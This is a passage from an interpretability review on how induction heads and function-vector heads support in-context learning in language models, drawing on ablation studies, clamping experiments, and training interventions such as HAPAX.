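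In tests of Llama-3-8B on seven classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt, removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels, correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the top 3% of task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%.

Removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing task-recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped considerably. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads help few-shot accuracy mainly by identifying the possible labels. This would explain some of the earlier results, since a model that no longer answers "positive" or "negative" will fail even if it can still tell good reviews from bad ones.

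This explanation fits Crosbie and Shutova's results less well. They compared only the probabilities of the valid labels and counted the most probable one as the model's answer, so the model couldn't fail by producing some other word. Llama's accuracy on repeated letters still fell almost to chance, so induction heads probably also help the model choose between the labels, at least in that task.

Translation accuracy also depends on heads that make different contributions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a word rather than the word itself. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads from one translation prompt to another could change the language of the answer, while moving the outputs of concept induction heads changed its meaning. Translating a word requires both, so removing either group causes a similar drop in accuracy.

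That makes it hard to say which group "drives" translation. It also suggests that the prefix-matching score may miss some relevant heads that copy meanings, because a string of random tokens has little meaning to copy.

Accuracy and loss can even move in conflicting directions on the same answers. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* tested Pythia models on prompts whose examples follow a hidden rule and whose answer is one of two labels. It measured how far the log-probability of the right label exceeded that of the wrong one. In one setting, removing both the heads that support the right label and those that oppose it lowered this lead by 0.14 nats on average but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. This is possible because a small change in the lead can correct a wrong answer, while a large drop on another prompt may leave the answer unchanged.

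In another setting, removing the supporting heads lowered the lead by 0.25 nats, and removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together had almost no effect. A group of heads with no overall effect on few-shot answers may therefore still contain heads that strongly influence them. The models were fairly small and their accuracy was often not far above chance, so these effects may differ in size in larger models.

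### Heads that change type during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training, using eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, and kept rising.

Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high prefix-matching scores early in training. Those scores later fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

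One hypothesis is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and that the model learns the simpler mechanism first, then replaces it in some heads with one that works better. This fits the order in which the heads appear and the small effect of removing induction heads with low function-vector scores. It doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high prefix-matching score.

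The other explanation is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. Their prefix-matching scores would then fall because their attention is split between several functions. Yin and Steinhardt see a serious problem with this explanation, because removing function-vector heads that don't have high induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy.

That objection is probably weaker than it looks. Only the top 2% of heads for prefix matching were spared from removal, and the typical function-vector head ranks at around the 90th to 95th percentile on that measure. Most of the removed heads could therefore still have been better at prefix matching than the great majority of heads in the model.

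*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gives an example of what a combined head might do. It studies addition problems in which every example answer is one too high, such as "1+1=3", so the model has to add one to the usual sum. The heads involved are structured like an induction circuit, but together they write the operation "add one" instead of a token to copy, with each head contributing a different piece. Experiments on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral gave promising signs of the same mechanism. These findings make the second explanation more believable, although they don't show that the heads began as ordinary induction heads.

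A falling score is also weak evidence that a head has stopped taking part in induction. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models with about a billion active parameters during training and found that the early and final sets of induction heads overlapped by only about a third.

Some of the early heads became *attention sinks*, which attend mostly to the first token, and removing them no longer harmed copying. Others began attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after that occurrence, so they no longer counted as induction heads, but removing them still harmed copying. Xu classified heads by where they attend and didn't measure function-vector scores, so we can't tell whether the heads that Yin and Steinhardt followed changed in the same way.

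Researchers can trace the grown model's copied heads back to the original four layers. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the third layer, while six of its 12 strongest function-vector heads descend from two heads in the fourth. Many of the final induction and function-vector heads therefore have different ancestors from each other, but the ancestors of the function-vector heads could still have done induction for a while.

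Researchers have to intervene in training to find out whether a model needs induction heads in order to develop function-vector heads, because observing the heads as they change can't show this. Şahin and colleagues intervened by reducing the pressure to copy, and found that models could still learn few-shot tasks.

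## Do interventions during training support the same attributions?

Ablation shows what a finished model relies on. An intervention during training shows what a model needs to acquire an ability, and it gives the model time to develop a substitute. Suppose removing the induction heads from a finished model raises its late loss by 0.3 nats, but a model trained without them from the start ends up only 0.05 nats worse. Both numbers can be right, because the first measures how much the finished model relies on these heads and the second measures how hard they are to replace.

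A model might also need a head early in training to learn something else, and later stop using it. Ablating that head at the end of training would then have no effect.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that ablating an induction head in the final model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Repeating the ablation at 200 checkpoints shows whether the model needs the head at each one, but still doesn't show what would have happened if induction heads had never formed.

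### Making induction possible in one layer

Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer so that a single layer could do induction. An ordinary induction head needs an earlier head to mark each token with the one before it. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position j with the key at the position before:

new key at j = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j − 1)

Here α is a number that each head learns in training, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key because nothing comes before it.

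In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the new key at "sat" contains part of the key for "cat". The query at the second "cat" can match that part, so the head attends to "sat". The values aren't mixed, so the head copies "sat". This works best when σ(α) is small. At 0.5, the first "cat" would match the query as well as "sat" does, because half of its new key would still be the original key for "cat". *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proves for a related design that a single head in one layer is enough for induction.

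If induction heads are the main source of the gain from context, smeared keys should produce a phase change in one-layer models and perhaps an earlier one in deeper models. If induction is only one of several major sources, part of the gain should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fit the first prediction. With smeared keys, the one-layer model developed the large token-loss difference that an ordinary one-layer model never reaches, and the two-layer model developed it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues mention larger models but present results only for one and two layers.

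They conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain from context. They add that larger models may well have other mechanisms, and that the mechanism could still change later in training.

Smeared keys could help with more than induction, however. They let any head's attention depend on two adjacent tokens instead of one, so a head could match "New York" and not just "York". Some of the one-layer model's gain could come from abilities like this.

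### Clamping parts of the circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened more precisely. They *clamped* parts of the induction circuit, replacing a computation with a perfect version of it throughout training and letting the model learn the rest.

Their model is a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. Each prompt shows two images of handwritten characters with labels, then a new copy of one of the images, and the model has to give that image's label. The labels change at random from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise them. Accuracy first stays at about 50%, because the model has learned only to choose between the two labels in the prompt. Accuracy then rises suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads form.

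Singh and colleagues explain the sudden rise with a toy model in which three quantities have to be learned together. In its simplest form, the loss is

loss = ½ (1 − abc)²

and training changes a at the rate (1 − abc) · bc. If a, b and c all start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so almost nothing happens until all three have grown. If b and c are clamped at 1, the rate is 1 − a, which starts at 0.9, and the loss falls smoothly from the beginning. A part that still learns suddenly when everything else is clamped therefore probably contains smaller parts that depend on each other.

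They applied the same test to the transformer:

| Clamped from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Where one first-layer head attends (always one token back) | Almost no change |
| Everything the first layer supplies | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
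| Finding the right label | Smooth fall |
| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth fall |

They conclude that the phase change comes from three parts that have to develop together: passing on the previous token, matching the query to it, and copying the label. When the researchers increased the number of possible labels, copying took much longer to learn but matching didn't, although most earlier work had treated copying as the easy part. Increasing the number of image classes slowed the learning of matching instead.

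Testing checkpoints from ordinary training would not have revealed all of this. When Singh and colleagues inserted the perfect matching step into each checkpoint, the loss still dropped suddenly, even though the model learns copying smoothly if they clamp matching throughout training. They therefore describe ablations of checkpoints as correlational evidence about learning, although each ablation is a causal test of that checkpoint.

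They also compared ablating individual heads with training them. In the finished model, removing any second-layer head except the strongest had almost no effect, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only a point or two. Keeping the strongest and removing the other seven left accuracy at about 98%. When they trained new models with only one working second-layer head, each of the eight heads learned the task, although more slowly. No single head is necessary, either in the finished model or for learning, but the model may still need induction.

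The theoretical study *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the circuit can also form with little contribution from the rest of the model. It uses 19 quantities to describe the training of a small model, and three of them together form an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head formed slightly faster than usual.

These results come from artificial tasks that the models can solve only by using the context. They explain how an induction circuit forms, but they can't show how much it contributes to predicting ordinary text.

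### Training that discourages copying

Şahin and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on ordinary text. Their training method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX leaves a token out of the training loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared together in the context. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier, predicting "Dursley" after the next "Mrs" does not count toward the loss. The model still receives the repeated words as context.

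However, if the next word is "Potter", that prediction does count. Copying therefore never reduces the training loss, and it increases the loss when the copied token is wrong. At every position that counts, any token that has already followed the current one is wrong. So HAPAX removes the incentive to copy and also trains the model to find the earlier match and lower the probability of the token that came next.

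Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, one normally and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7% of the tokens. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The amount of training isn't the reason, because a third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, repeated tokens correctly 93.5% of the time after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

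The HAPAX model copied less than the ordinary model but did not stop copying, and its copying probably recovered somewhat after step 5,000. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores lowered the probability of the token that should be copied. Şahin and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining matching comes from the model's random starting weights. The loss may also explain some of it, because a head has to find the earlier match before it can suppress the token that followed.

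### Few-shot learning without much copying

The researchers then gave both models 34 "abstractive" tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking one out of the query. Each prompt had five examples. In some tasks the right answer can still appear as the answer to one of the examples, so they repeated the test with prompts that excluded it. The table gives accuracy in percent:

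| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Factual knowledge and sequences (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

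On average, the HAPAX model does about as well as the ordinary one, and better when the answer is excluded from the examples so that copying can't help. However, excluding the answer can favor a model trained to avoid repetition. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative" and the right answer is "positive", all five examples must say "negative", so it is reasonable to answer "negative" again. On the sentiment task, excluding the answer lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7% and raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%.

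The first two rows are more informative, because excluding the answer makes almost no difference there. The HAPAX model gave the right past tense 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, and the right plural 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.9%. Part of this lead may come from the HAPAX model making fewer copying mistakes. Still, these results are good evidence that a model can learn such tasks from examples without strong inductive copying. Translation accuracy was too low in both models to be informative.

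A comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter version that leaves out near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It reduced copying by 89%, but average accuracy on the standard prompts fell to 10.9%. This version trained on fewer than half of the tokens, so the drop in accuracy could come from less training as well as less copying.

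### What happened to the token-loss difference

In two further pairs of runs with different random seeds, the token-loss difference in the ordinary models peaked at 0.45 nats around step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative. But few-shot accuracy with the answer excluded developed at the same time in both kinds of model. It stayed below 3% until step 3,000, well after the ordinary models' token-loss difference had levelled off, and then rose.

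Şahin and colleagues also calculated the token-loss difference using only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no sudden rise, and the HAPAX model did at least as well. They conclude that the usual measure mainly reflects copying and gives little information about when abstractive few-shot learning develops.

That supports part of the original attribution, because the sudden early rise seems to depend on induction. But we can't use the HAPAX model to measure how much of the 0.42 nats comes from induction heads. It has learned to avoid repeated pairs, which are probably more common at position 500 than at position 50, so its loss would rise more at the later position. A model that simply couldn't copy would probably have a higher token-loss difference than one that suppresses copying.

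### When the model finds a substitute

Before choosing HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to directly prevent induction heads from forming by adding a penalty for prefix matching to the training loss. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to repeat random tokens, because its heads attended one position away from the usual place and got the information from there.

They also reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many induction heads as normal training. As long as copying lowers the loss, training seems to produce some mechanism for it. If an ability survives when an experiment blocks one kind of head, the result may therefore show only that the model learned the ability another way.

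A finished model can rely on a few strong previous-token heads even if they aren't necessary for learning the tasks. Removing the top two from the ordinary model reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The same kind of ablation did less harm in the HAPAX model, and less still in the stricter version. Someone who ablated only the ordinary model could easily have concluded that a model needs these heads to learn the tasks.

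### Do stronger induction heads make a model rely on them?

Researchers can also encourage induction. *Patterning* (2026) reweighted the training examples of a small language model, using the component of the susceptibilities that links repeated patterns in the data to the induction circuit. Amplifying these patterns made induction heads form earlier and become stronger, and suppressing them prevented the circuit from forming. This confirms that the component identifies data that matter for the circuit, although it explained only a small share of the variance.

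A model with stronger induction heads doesn't necessarily rely on them more. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by adding copying exercises to the training data of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string. Other versions reversed the second string or chose its order at random. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. All versions used the same amount of computation.

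In the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers. They did not make the models consistently better at learning from examples. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of 19 few-shot tasks. Adding exercises also made predictions of held-out text worse at every size, raising the loss by about 0.17 nats at the smallest size and 0.06 at the largest.

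Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and, separately, the same number of random heads. The table compares natural text alone with the version that repeats strings in the original order. It gives the percentage change in the average score on the few-shot tasks, and the gap is the first change minus the second:

| Parameters | Training data | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Gap |
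|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Natural text | −22.6 | +17.0 | −39.6 |
| 0.13 billion | With exercises | −4.9 | +7.3 | −12.2 |
| 0.5 billion | Natural text | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.4 |
| 0.5 billion | With exercises | −10.3 | +3.8 | −14.1 |
| 1 billion | Natural text | −19.5 | −4.0 | −15.5 |
| 1 billion | With exercises | −14.5 | −2.6 | −11.9 |

At every size, removing induction heads did more harm to the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model depends on, while the exercises produce more redundant ones.

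Their distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap is larger for the model with exercises, which reverses the conclusion. At 0.13 billion, removing random heads raised the score by 17%, so the measurement must be quite noisy. At a billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had 12 heads with positive induction scores, compared with 6 in the other model, so the model with more of these heads also relied on them more. The clearest example of stronger heads without greater reliance is therefore the smallest model, which also has the noisiest control.

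### Where training experiments and ablation agree

Ablation and training experiments give fairly consistent results about the token-loss difference. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminates almost all of it. A one-layer model develops the difference when smeared keys make induction possible, and a billion-parameter model does not develop it when training discourages copying. Because these experiments have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than any one of them.

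Interventions during training also agree with ablations of ordinary models about abstractive few-shot tasks. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them lowered its few-shot accuracy, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's ablations.

Copying may explain the apparent conflict between this and Crosbie and Shutova's results. They found that removing induction heads from Llama greatly reduced its performance on tasks with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", but those labels appear in the prompt, so copying can help. The HAPAX model also did much worse on tasks where the answer could be copied from the prompt. For example, its accuracy at picking the first of three words was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

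The HAPAX results count against the idea that a model must go through a sudden phase change, with many strong induction heads, before developing function-vector heads. They don't rule out a weaker dependence, because the HAPAX model still had some heads that matched earlier tokens, and function-vector heads could have developed from those. They also don't show that function-vector heads develop independently in ordinary training, where induction heads are available and some seem to change type. Researchers could test this by training a model normally until induction heads form, discouraging copying from then on, and comparing when function-vector heads appear.
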